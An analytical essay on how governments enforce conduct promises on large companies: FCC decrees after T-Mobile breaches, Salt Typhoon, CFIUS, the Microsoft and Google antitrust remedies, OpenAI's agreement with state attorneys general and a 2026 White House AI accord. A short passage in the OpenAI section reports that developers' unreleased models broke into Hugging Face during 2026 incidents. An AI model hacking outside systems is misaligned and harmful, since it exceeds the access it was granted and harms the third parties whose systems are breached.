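The FCC also signs consent decrees, again without a judge, with carriers that lose customers' data. In 2015 AT&T paid $25 million and had to adopt a written security program after call-center employees gave customers' information to outsiders (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). In 2024 the FCC signed further decrees with TracFone, AT&T and T-Mobile. TracFone's emphasized web applications, AT&T's dealt with vendors that hold customer data, and T-Mobile's introduced a "zero-trust framework", which assumes that attackers may already be inside the network (JD Supra, *And T-Mobile Makes Three*).

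T-Mobile's decree followed breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In the first, a hacker got into a test system by imitating a legitimate connection, guessed passwords for other servers and copied data about 76.6 million people. In another, T-Mobile set the permissions on a software interface incorrectly, and an attacker used it to collect data from about 37 million accounts.

In the FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024), T-Mobile agreed to pay a $15.75 million penalty and spend another $15.75 million on security over two years. The penalty came to about 21 cents for each person affected by the 2021 breach. The FCC expected that the necessary improvements would probably cost about ten times the penalty, so the required spending would cover only about a tenth of that cost.

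The decree also requires a security chief who reports regularly to the chief executive and the board. The security chief must tell them about any breach that affects more than 500 customers and that the company must report to a government, within 48 hours of confirming it. This rule is useful because directors cannot later say they were not informed.

An independent assessor must check compliance. T-Mobile proposes and pays the assessor, and the FCC can object to its choice. But several clauses weaken the check:

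- If T-Mobile disagrees with a finding, it can satisfy its obligations on that point by explaining its objection in good faith.
- The FCC will not penalize a breach of the decree that has harmed no customers if T-Mobile has a reasonable plan to fix it and carries the plan out.
- "Reasonable" care means care in line with industry norms or the company's own risk assessment. If the whole industry is careless, a careless company may comply.
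- The network covered by the decree excludes the parts that support wireless and internet service.
- The decree protects only records of customers' telephone service, such as the features they bought. Those records made up a very small part of what the 2021 hacker took, so a database holding only Social Security numbers would apparently fall outside the main security duties.

Little is known about the results. The first assessment covered the year to late March 2026, and the FCC must keep the report confidential as far as the law allows. A follow-up will cover the next year, and the decree expires in September 2027.

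One event suggests that T-Mobile's security had improved, though the decree probably contributed little to this. In 2024 the company found Chinese hackers in its systems after months of searching. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the compromised machine, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The decree took effect only at the end of that September and gave the company another 180 days to put a compliance plan in place. T-Mobile had been spending heavily on security since the 2021 breach. The FCC's investigation, which began the month that breach was discovered, may have encouraged this spending, but the breach and the lawsuits that followed would have done so too.

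### Salt Typhoon

The hackers at T-Mobile belonged to a group known as Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese government. The group broke into at least nine American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of politicians, including Donald Trump during his 2024 campaign. The FBI later confirmed that the hackers had copied some information from the systems that carriers use for police wiretaps. Congress had required carriers to make their networks easy for the police to tap, which also gave foreign spies a valuable target.

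In 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency commissioned a report that described "major structural vulnerabilities" in the telephone networks, and the agency withheld it for four years (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. It is uncertain whether publication would have prevented them, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness identified in the report, an old system through which telephone networks exchange information, for early reconnaissance but not to break in.

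Intrusions like these are hard to prevent with security duties tied to individual companies, because an attacker can target whichever carrier has the weakest defenses. Team Telecom reviews carriers because of their foreign ownership, so American-owned carriers such as Verizon and AT&T generally have no such agreement covering their main networks. The FCC's decrees bind a carrier only after a breach, and largely address the weakness behind that breach.

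In January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC tried to impose security requirements on the whole industry. It ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, and that carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. It also proposed a rule that would require carriers, broadcasters and others to write and carry out security plans.

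The FCC withdrew both in November 2025 by a vote of two to one. In the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the new majority argued that CALEA's security clause covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and that the agency could not enforce its reading without first adopting rules. It also called the ruling vague and inflexible, and said it was rushed through without public comment. It preferred the carriers' voluntary commitments to fix known flaws faster, review who has access to their systems and share information about attacks. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), industry groups welcomed the change, saying that it preserved the agility carriers need.

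In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez called the commitments "handshake agreements without teeth". The majority had listed security requirements that carriers already faced under other laws. She answered that this list proved the FCC accepted the need for requirements, and that the existing ones had not addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

The majority's legal objections were serious, and a court might well have agreed with them. But they were objections to the ruling, and the withdrawn proposal would have supplied what the ruling lacked, including public comment and a formal rule. Gomez had suggested a bipartisan rulemaking to fix the problems, but the majority declined. According to the FCC's order, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, the kind of problem that a short list of basic requirements can address.

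The carriers may have made real improvements under their voluntary commitments, but outsiders cannot confirm it. In June 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee asked AT&T and Verizon for documents showing that they had removed the hackers, and by mid-November she had not received them.

### What an inspector can check

Some terms in these agreements can produce clear evidence of a breach, while others mainly require a company to have a document.

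| Term | What an inspector can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a security officer | Whether someone holds the job | Whether managers listen |
| Get approval for foreign employees' access | Whether access records match the approved list | Whether approved employees misuse their access |
| Report breaches promptly | How long the company took, once the breach is known | Breaches that nobody detected or disclosed |
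| Spend $15.75 million on security | Whether the company spent it | Whether the network became safer |
| Require more than a password to log in | Which accounts lack the protection | Whether the exceptions for "burdensome" cases are justified |
| Maintain a "reasonably designed" security program | Whether the documents and training exist | Whether the program would stop an attacker |

CFIUS has enforced the simple terms. In 2024 it obtained $8.5 million from a company whose majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee defunct. CFIUS could see this violation without technical judgment. In 2018 it fined another company $1 million, partly because the company never established the security policies it had promised.

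A security officer and an audit are still worth having because they give someone inside the company a duty to find problems and give the government someone to question. But neither measures how well the network would resist an attack. KPMG tested Bell Atlantic's ordering systems by using them, but the T-Mobile decree does not require the assessor to try to break in. An assessor who hired skilled hackers for a month and reported how far they got would learn more than one who read the security policy, though a better attacker might succeed where they failed.

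### Leverage without a lawsuit

Team Telecom and CFIUS can demand security promises from a company that wants a license or a merger without accusing it of anything, whereas an antitrust court can act only after the government has brought a case about harm to competition. The two agencies can also ask for more later. CFIUS can sometimes reopen a deal it has approved, seek a court injunction or require the company to notify it of future deals for up to five years. These powers suit security, where threats change quickly and proof of harm may come too late. But the agreements get little outside scrutiny, because no judge reviews the terms when the parties sign and the public often never sees them.

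The strongest threat, losing a license, works best against small companies. The FCC revoked China Telecom's license in 2021, citing security risks and the company's "lack of candor, trustworthiness, and reliability" before the agency, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). The agency could hardly do the same to T-Mobile, which serves about 120 million customers, so it has to rely on fines and supervision.

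*Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) found that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom kept equipment and network connections in the United States after the FCC had denied or revoked their licenses. The FCC can limit what the companies sell, but it could not remove what they had installed. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the remaining networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That does not show that the company took part in the hacking, but a useful remedy would have to cover equipment as well as sales.

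A similar agreement with an AI developer is possible in some cases. If a foreign government's investment fund wanted a board seat at a developer, CFIUS could step in, because it reviews some investments that fall short of a purchase. It could require a security officer, a list of everyone able to copy the model's weights, and a log that inspectors could compare with the list. These measures would help prevent theft of the weights, which resembles the intrusions that carriers face. They would do much less to stop a paying customer from getting the model's help with a weapon, because that customer is an authorized user. CFIUS also could not impose them on a developer whose investors were all American, even if its model was more dangerous.

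## Technical committees in the Microsoft and Google cases

Court orders against Microsoft and Google let technical committees of outside experts read the company's source code, question its engineers and hear complaints from its rivals. That is far deeper access than the assessor who reviews T-Mobile's security has. Courts turned to such committees when conduct rules moved from telephone networks to software. Software can favor its owner in ways that only someone reading the code would notice, whereas Judge Greene could see unequal access to telephone networks in the number of digits a customer had to dial.

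### Microsoft's protocols

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Netscape's web browser and the Java programming language threatened to let programs run on any operating system, and Microsoft had used contracts and product design to stop both from spreading. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that this broke the law. In June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications such as Office.

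The D.C. Circuit upheld the central finding in 2001 but threw out the breakup order. Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on remedies and had given secret interviews to reporters during the case. The appeals court sent the case to a new judge. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, gave up on a breakup and settled. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the consent decree in November 2002 and rejected most of the tougher terms that nine states and the District of Columbia wanted.

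The decree barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software. Its most ambitious clause required Microsoft to license its communication protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges messages with a server, for example to log in a user or open a shared file. Microsoft had to license them so that a rival's server could work with Windows computers as smoothly as its own. The hope was that software running on rival servers would one day threaten Windows as Netscape had.

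A protocol license is useless without an accurate description of the protocol, and Microsoft didn't have one. Its engineers had built the protocols into Windows over many years without writing full specifications for outsiders. The technical committee, which had three members and its own engineers, tested Microsoft's protocol documentation by trying to write working software from it. Like KPMG's test of Bell Atlantic, this exposed many errors and gaps.

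In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents, and hundreds of its employees worked on them. It also accepted two more years of oversight for the protocol clause. In January 2008 the documents were still incomplete, and Kollar-Kotelly extended the rest of the decree at the request of several states, stressing that she did not mean it as a punishment. A further extension by agreement kept the decree in force until May 2011, so it lasted eight and a half years instead of the planned five.

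Only a few dozen companies took licenses, and only some of those sold products based on them. In articles from 2007 and 2009, the law professor William Page and Seldon Childers found that enforcing the clause had been much harder than the court expected and had done little to create a rival platform. They also questioned whether the accuracy of the documents was the right measure of compliance, since little was known about what licensees needed. The economist Carl Shapiro went further in *Microsoft: A Remedial Failure* (2009), arguing that the decree never restored the competition that Microsoft's conduct had destroyed.

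The committee spent years correcting Microsoft's protocol documents, but some of the developers most interested in them could not accept the license terms. One example is Samba, free software that lets other computers share files with Windows machines. Its developers could not work under a license that charged royalties and demanded secrecy. They got the documents in December 2007 through a separate European Commission case against Microsoft, for a single payment of €10,000. Two months later, Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of protocol documents online for anyone to read.

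According to Digiday's *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges*, a number of observers think the decree turned out much better than people first expected, because it left room for innovation in a sector that Microsoft would otherwise have dominated. Google benefited in 2007, when it complained that the search tool built into Windows Vista put its own desktop search program at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista. The ban on retaliation may have protected other young companies too, though nobody can observe threats that Microsoft didn't make.

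### The search judgment

Google became the defendant in a monopoly case in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and search text advertising, mainly through exclusive deals that paid Apple, phone makers and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. He ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025, and entered a judgment on December 5. Google never agreed to the judgment, so it is not a consent decree, but the court can punish a breach as contempt in the same way.

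During the case, chatbots such as ChatGPT became a plausible alternative to search engines. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta explains that the remedies were as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition in search. Google objected that AI products lay outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta answered that a remedy may reach an emerging market if the illegal conduct could otherwise carry over into it, citing Kollar-Kotelly's 2002 ruling against Microsoft.

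A court can therefore regulate an AI product without finding a monopoly in AI, but in this case the government had first proved a monopoly in another market. The reasoning would apply to Google's Gemini or to an AI product from another company with an established monopoly, but not to a developer that sells only AI.

The two sides also disagreed about which AI products the judgment should cover. The plaintiffs' draft covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google's draft listed narrow categories and could have missed new products. Mehta based the test on function, so the judgment covers a generative AI product if one of its main purposes is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics. The Gemini app qualifies, and so would a successor with the same purpose.

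The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) imposes four main duties:

- **Default deals.** Google may still pay for default placement, but no deal can last more than a year. It cannot make a phone maker install Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to get the Google Play app store, or pay anyone to exclude rival search engines, browsers or chatbots. Apple must be free to promote rivals.
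- **Index data.** Google must give approved rivals a list of every web page in its search index, with details such as when it last visited the page and how likely the page is to be spam. The rivals pay only the marginal cost.
- **User data.** At least twice, Google must share the data on users' behavior that it uses to build two of its ranking systems, after steps to protect privacy. It does not have to share the systems themselves.
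- **Syndication.** Rivals can license Google's search results and text ads for five years while they build their own.

The syndication license is designed to reduce rivals' reliance on Google over time. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its U.S. queries, and the cap then falls. Google cannot waive the cap, and rivals must submit to audits. The telephone rules that forced local companies to lease their networks had no similar built-in phase-out.

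Google's quality standard is weaker than the one AT&T's local companies faced. Google must give rivals speed and reliability equivalent to what its other syndication customers received when Mehta entered the judgment. It doesn't have to match the service its own search engine gets, so it could make that engine faster without breaching the judgment. A similar clause for an AI developer would entitle a competing coding assistant to the same service as other API customers, even if the developer's own assistant got better service.

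### Who counts as a competitor

Only a "qualified competitor" gets the data or the syndication license. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, in consultation with the technical committee.

Google wanted every qualified competitor to requalify each year. It argued that a company might promise to compete, collect valuable data about Google's users and then resell Google's results under its own name. The plaintiffs said annual renewal was red tape and preferred to audit companies when something looked suspicious. Mehta sided with Google because leaked user data might already have done damage by the time of an audit. He thought established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble renewing.

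Mehta was probably right about the data, though the rule gives Google a regular opportunity to object to its rivals. The rule also shows that an access order can include a security test without letting the dominant company administer it. AT&T administered its own test for years through its connecting boxes.

### Why Google kept Chrome

The plaintiffs had asked for an immediate sale of Google's Chrome browser and a possible later sale of its Android operating system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Mehta refused both, and NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* quotes him as saying the government had "overreached". Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, and he saw no sufficient link between that conduct and its ownership of Chrome or Android.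 He also refused to ban payments for default placement because a ban would hurt companies that depend on the money, such as browser makers.

Mehta also saw less need for a drastic remedy, whose effects he could not predict, because well-funded generative AI companies seemed better placed to challenge Google than most traditional search engines had been. Montoya thinks the opposite has happened since, as Google has built Gemini into search. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic are serious rivals to Google, but neither has a comparable search business through which to distribute a chatbot.

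### A better-equipped committee

The plaintiffs had a technical committee in mind for Google from the start, and its design corrects some weaknesses of Microsoft's.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Who chooses them | The plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one each, and those two choose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three chooses the rest |
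| What they can inspect | Source code, documents and staff | Source code, algorithms, internal systems, documents and staff |
| Regular reports | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Use of findings in court | Not allowed | Allowed when a plaintiff seeks to enforce the judgment |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |

The rule on evidence may be the most important change. If Microsoft's committee found a violation, the government could not show the committee's report to the judge and had to prove the violation with other evidence. Google's committee can write a report that the judge will read. The new selection rule also matters because Google's appointee cannot veto the last two members.

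The judgment includes rules meant to keep the experts independent of Google, which pays their bills. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, and cannot do so for a year after leaving. If Google thinks an expense is unreasonable, it must put the disputed money in escrow and prove its case. Google must also appoint a compliance officer whom the plaintiffs approve, so that people can take complaints to someone inside the company.

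The committee cannot order Google to do anything; it advises the plaintiffs, who decide whether to go to court. Its members cannot speak publicly about their work, and rivals have no right to enforce the judgment themselves. Some critics quoted by Digiday therefore called the committee toothless, although one advertising consultant, Matt Prohaska, thought it could still curb Google. Much of the committee's influence depends on whether the Justice Department stays interested for the judgment's six years. The department lost interest in the restrictions on the Bell companies within five. The states can also enforce the judgment after consulting the department, which gives some protection if federal enforcement weakens.

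If Google breaks the rules, a plaintiff can ask the court to extend them for at least another four years. The plaintiff can make this request up to four years after the judgment expires, so Google gains little from delaying compliance until the end of the term.

### The first months

The judgment called for a complete committee within 60 days, by early February 2026. The court appointed the first three members on January 21, but they spent the next two months negotiating contracts with Google and the plaintiffs about pay, confidentiality and legal protection. They started work on March 30. By May 4, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), they had created a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, set up secure computer systems, and nominated the last two members. They had also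 demanded Google's existing syndication contracts, which they needed to draft the standard license, and Google had begun to hand them over.

Other matters moved slowly:

- Google sent the first draft of the agreement governing access to its source code on April 14, more than four months after the judgment. By May 4 nobody had signed it.
- On April 2 the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee who knew about data security standards. A month later Google had still not named the person.
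- The plaintiffs rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer. They approved the second, Alphabet's head of enterprise risk management, on March 26.

Every week of delay benefits Google, though the delay doesn't prove bad faith, since a new institution needs contracts and Google had reasons to be careful about its source code. The plaintiffs expected rivals to get access to data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Mehta had expected a year of preparation and set the six-year term accordingly. A permanent body of experts, with contracts and security clearances already in place, could start the week a judge signed an order.

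### The fight over rivals' secrets

The committee needs rivals' help to find violations, so rivals need to be able to trust it with their secrets. But Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations and says it cannot do so without seeing the information behind them. In spring 2026 the two sides asked Mehta to decide how much of that information Google could see.

In the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), Google asked for all third-party documents, submissions and data that the technical committee "considered". It argued that anything less would deny it due process, because the committee was making recommendations about its valuable property. The plaintiffs would give it only the material that the committee relied on. In their example, a company called Acme urges the committee to adopt a particular rate for lowering the syndication cap. If the committee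 runs its own tests and arrives at the same rate without relying on Acme, they argued, Google has no need to see Acme's submission.

Some rivals were already worried that Google would find out they had spoken to the committee. In his May 29 *Order* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Mehta sided mostly with the plaintiffs, because giving Google broad access could deter companies from coming forward. He saw no authority for giving a company that had already lost its case the same right to documents it had before trial. Google can still ask for more material and challenge a refusal in court.

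The states led by Colorado wanted to bar Google and its lawyers entirely from seeing the business plans that rivals must submit to become qualified competitors. Mehta agreed that the plans were extremely sensitive but declined to rule on access in advance. Google's lawyers can request a plan only if they believe in good faith that they need it to judge whether to object, and Mehta will settle any dispute. Google won a small point, which is that it gets access if a rival ignores a request to share the rival's information more widely within Google.

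The ruling is a sensible model for an AI case. A startup that reports unfair treatment by a developer usually depends on that developer's API, so it has more reason to fear exposure than a search engine does. But a committee that cannot reveal the startup's evidence may struggle to prove a complaint about a single customer's service, since the details would identify the startup.

By October the disputes had moved to the substance of the remedies. Google told Mehta that the enforcers' proposals went beyond anything he had imagined when he ordered remedies, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

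Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Google wants the court to overturn the finding of illegality, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The enforcers want to keep that finding but reverse the decision that let Google continue sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states say that unless that decision is reversed, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google wins, the judgment could end before rivals have benefited much from it.

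### Google's advertising technology

Google's other monopoly case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with a Google product called DFP. DFP offers the space to exchanges, including Google's AdX, which hold an auction each time a page loads. Many advertisers bid through another Google product, AdWords. Someone at Google compared the arrangement to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law by monopolizing the markets for exchanges and for publishers' software, and by tying AdX to DFP.

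The Justice Department and 17 states proposed three structural remedies: a sale of AdX, publication of the code by which DFP picks the winning ad, and a sale of the rest of DFP if the first two failed. Brinkema rejected all three in a two-page order on September 2, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed" in her opinion, unsealed two weeks later (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

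Montoya sets out her reasons. Separating the products would be complex and burdensome, and she thought that rules on data sharing and interoperability could achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and the plaintiffs had no committed buyer. She also worried that AI might threaten the stability and growth of the advertising that AdX sells, and that a sale could add to the disruption. The plaintiffs had replied that AI had produced no substitute for an ad exchange, and that Google's own AI products were hurting publishers by keeping readers away from their websites.

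Brinkema instead required DFP to work with rival exchanges as it does with AdX and to give them the same real-time data. AdWords cannot steer bids to Google's own products unless that serves the advertiser's stated goals. The Department of Justice (2026) described this as substantial relief. The rules last six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. Brinkema also rejected nearly all the proposed bans on retaliation. Mehta had done the same in the search case because he found such clauses too vague to enforce, as the extracts in Picker (2025, *Antitrust*) show. Microsoft's decree banned retaliation, so judges have become more reluctant to include such bans, even though rivals' willingness to complain depends on them.

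Montoya reports that a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance, while The News International's *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup, orders open auctions* (2026) describes an internal compliance monitor that Google must appoint. Inspection will be hard because an auction takes a fraction of a second and a small change to the code could tilt it toward AdX. The plaintiffs had argued that such software is too opaque for outsiders to police. Access to the source code partly answers that objection.

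Reading the code would tell a committee less about an AI developer. An auction program contains a rule that an engineer can read, but an AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. A committee would learn more by running the model. It could send the same thousand programming tasks through the public API and the developer's own assistant, then compare the speed and quality of the answers.

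The ad tech case is also heading for appeal. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department might challenge the court's refusal to order a sale. By October, Google was citing its own appeal as a reason to pause a related trial in New York. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail opposed the pause (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, looking at the same conduct, says only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it.

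### Timid judges or thin evidence

The Justice Department and the FTC have failed three times to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third failure was in the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Observers disagree about whether judges or enforcers are more to blame.

Critics such as Montoya think the judges were too timid. Brinkema wanted to avoid disrupting the market, but Montoya replies that it is undisrupted only because a monopolist has captured it. She also gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced one unfair tactic with another and had violated remedies ordered by authorities abroad. Similar history persuaded Greene in 1982 to prefer a breakup to a list of rules. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control to continue,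 along with its costs to publishers, advertisers and readers.

The other criticism is that the enforcers never showed in enough detail how a breakup would work. Mehta wrote that a remedy needs facts to support it, and he rejected one proposal for sharing advertising data because the plaintiffs had not shown how it would increase competition. In the ad tech case, Google stressed that the plaintiffs' lead technical expert had conceded that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. The plaintiffs did have strong testimony that rules would fail. All but one of the industry witnesses said that competition would not return while Google owned both products. But advertising executives, who can speak to whether customers would trust Google, usually cannot say how long it would take to rebuild AdX outside Google's computer systems.

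The Justice Department did offer some engineering evidence that a sale was feasible in a reasonable time, citing an internal Google analysis that the company had resisted disclosing. Brinkema's demand for a buyer was nearly impossible to satisfy because no company will commit billions of dollars before inspecting the business. AT&T avoided this problem in 1984 by giving its shareholders stock in the new companies, but AdX might depend too heavily on Google's advertisers to survive alone.

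Weak evidence seems the bigger problem, because the law gives judges little room to order drastic remedies without strong evidence. The appeals court threw out the Microsoft breakup partly because Jackson had not heard evidence on remedies, and every later judge knows that. The enforcers were also at a disadvantage against Google, since their expert had months to study software that Google's engineers had spent years building. Courts appoint technical committees only after choosing a remedy, too late for the experts to help with the choice, but federal judges can already appoint neutral experts earlier. A judge deciding whether to split up an AI developer could have such experts spend several months inside the company, finding out which products share a model, what separating them would cost, and how long customers would have worse service.

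## Promises AI developers have already made to governments

Google's duties came after it lost a trial. OpenAI accepted duties in October 2025 without a lawsuit, because it wanted to reorganize and two state attorneys general could have sued to block the reorganization. AI developers made most of their other promises to governments under much less legal pressure.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

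OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed letting a new for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

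Charity law gave the states their leverage. The people a charity serves usually cannot sue when it strays from its purpose, so the attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". California had authority because the nonprofit held charitable assets there. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge of the new company. That company would be a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In October the attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization, in return for about 20 promises.

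**Nonprofit control.** The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the nonprofit a special class of shares. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue other shares that vote on directors. These rights last only while the nonprofit holds the special shares, and its board may give them up.

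Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but identifies two weaknesses in the nonprofit's control. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. More seriously, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. The memorandum required OpenAI to add one more nonprofit-only director within a year. BT's 2005 undertakings were stricter because they kept Openreach's chief executive off the committee that ran BT's operations.

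OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The rule does not cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, and Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. Some decisions are also hard to classify. For example, releasing a model two weeks early to beat a competitor could be a question of marketing or of safety. Because the rule covers everything the safety committee does, the committee can bring such a decision under the rule by taking it up.

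OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require changes, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The nonprofit's stake in the company could still influence the committee. The nonprofit owns about 26 percent of the company and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these extra shares reward speed.

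The power to halt a release also comes late, since several of the 2026 incidents involved models that developers had not released. The committee oversees development as well, so it could have demanded safer testing, but only if it knew of a problem. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that nobody acted on them. It is not publicly known whether those warnings reached the committee.

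**Notice and information.** OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident, so the attorney general could first hear about one from the news.

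Other promises are looser. OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any effort would satisfy. It will publish its charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company, and it isn't. The memorandum also contains an access duty, but only to the nonprofit. The company must give the nonprofit models, API access, research and staff time for free, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about how much it needs.

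### Who could enforce the OpenAI agreement

No judge approved the California memorandum, and none supervises it. If OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court for an order to comply. OpenAI would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order, whereas a company under a consent decree risks contempt from the first breach. The attorney general also kept all existing powers over charities, and could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties. In principle, those powers cover a safety committee that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but the state would have to prove the motive.

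California's consent also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it. If OpenAI left out something serious, the state could still object, though a court would hesitate to undo a reorganization that investors had since relied on. An order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises is a more realistic remedy.

OpenAI and the attorney general can end their memorandum at any time by agreeing in writing. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI without anyone else's approval, much as the Justice Department relaxed the promise the Bell System made in 1913.

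Little is public about compliance. The meetings are private, and the memorandum does not require the state to report on them. Outsiders can check only the simplest terms, such as who sits on which board and whether the annual report appeared. By late October 2026 the first report and the extra nonprofit-only director were both due. That month a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they relied on consumer protection law, not on the 2025 agreements.

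### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Each company promised three main things:

- "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), and that stop it from hacking other systems
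- an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work
- a committee of the company's board to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump said he would name about ten people to oversee the effort, and the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made Congress's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

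The Biden administration had already collected voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the version that Nvidia signed, records the companies' intention to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Its first commitment was red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The 2026 accord is narrower, but some of its terms are easier to check, such as having an outside auditor.

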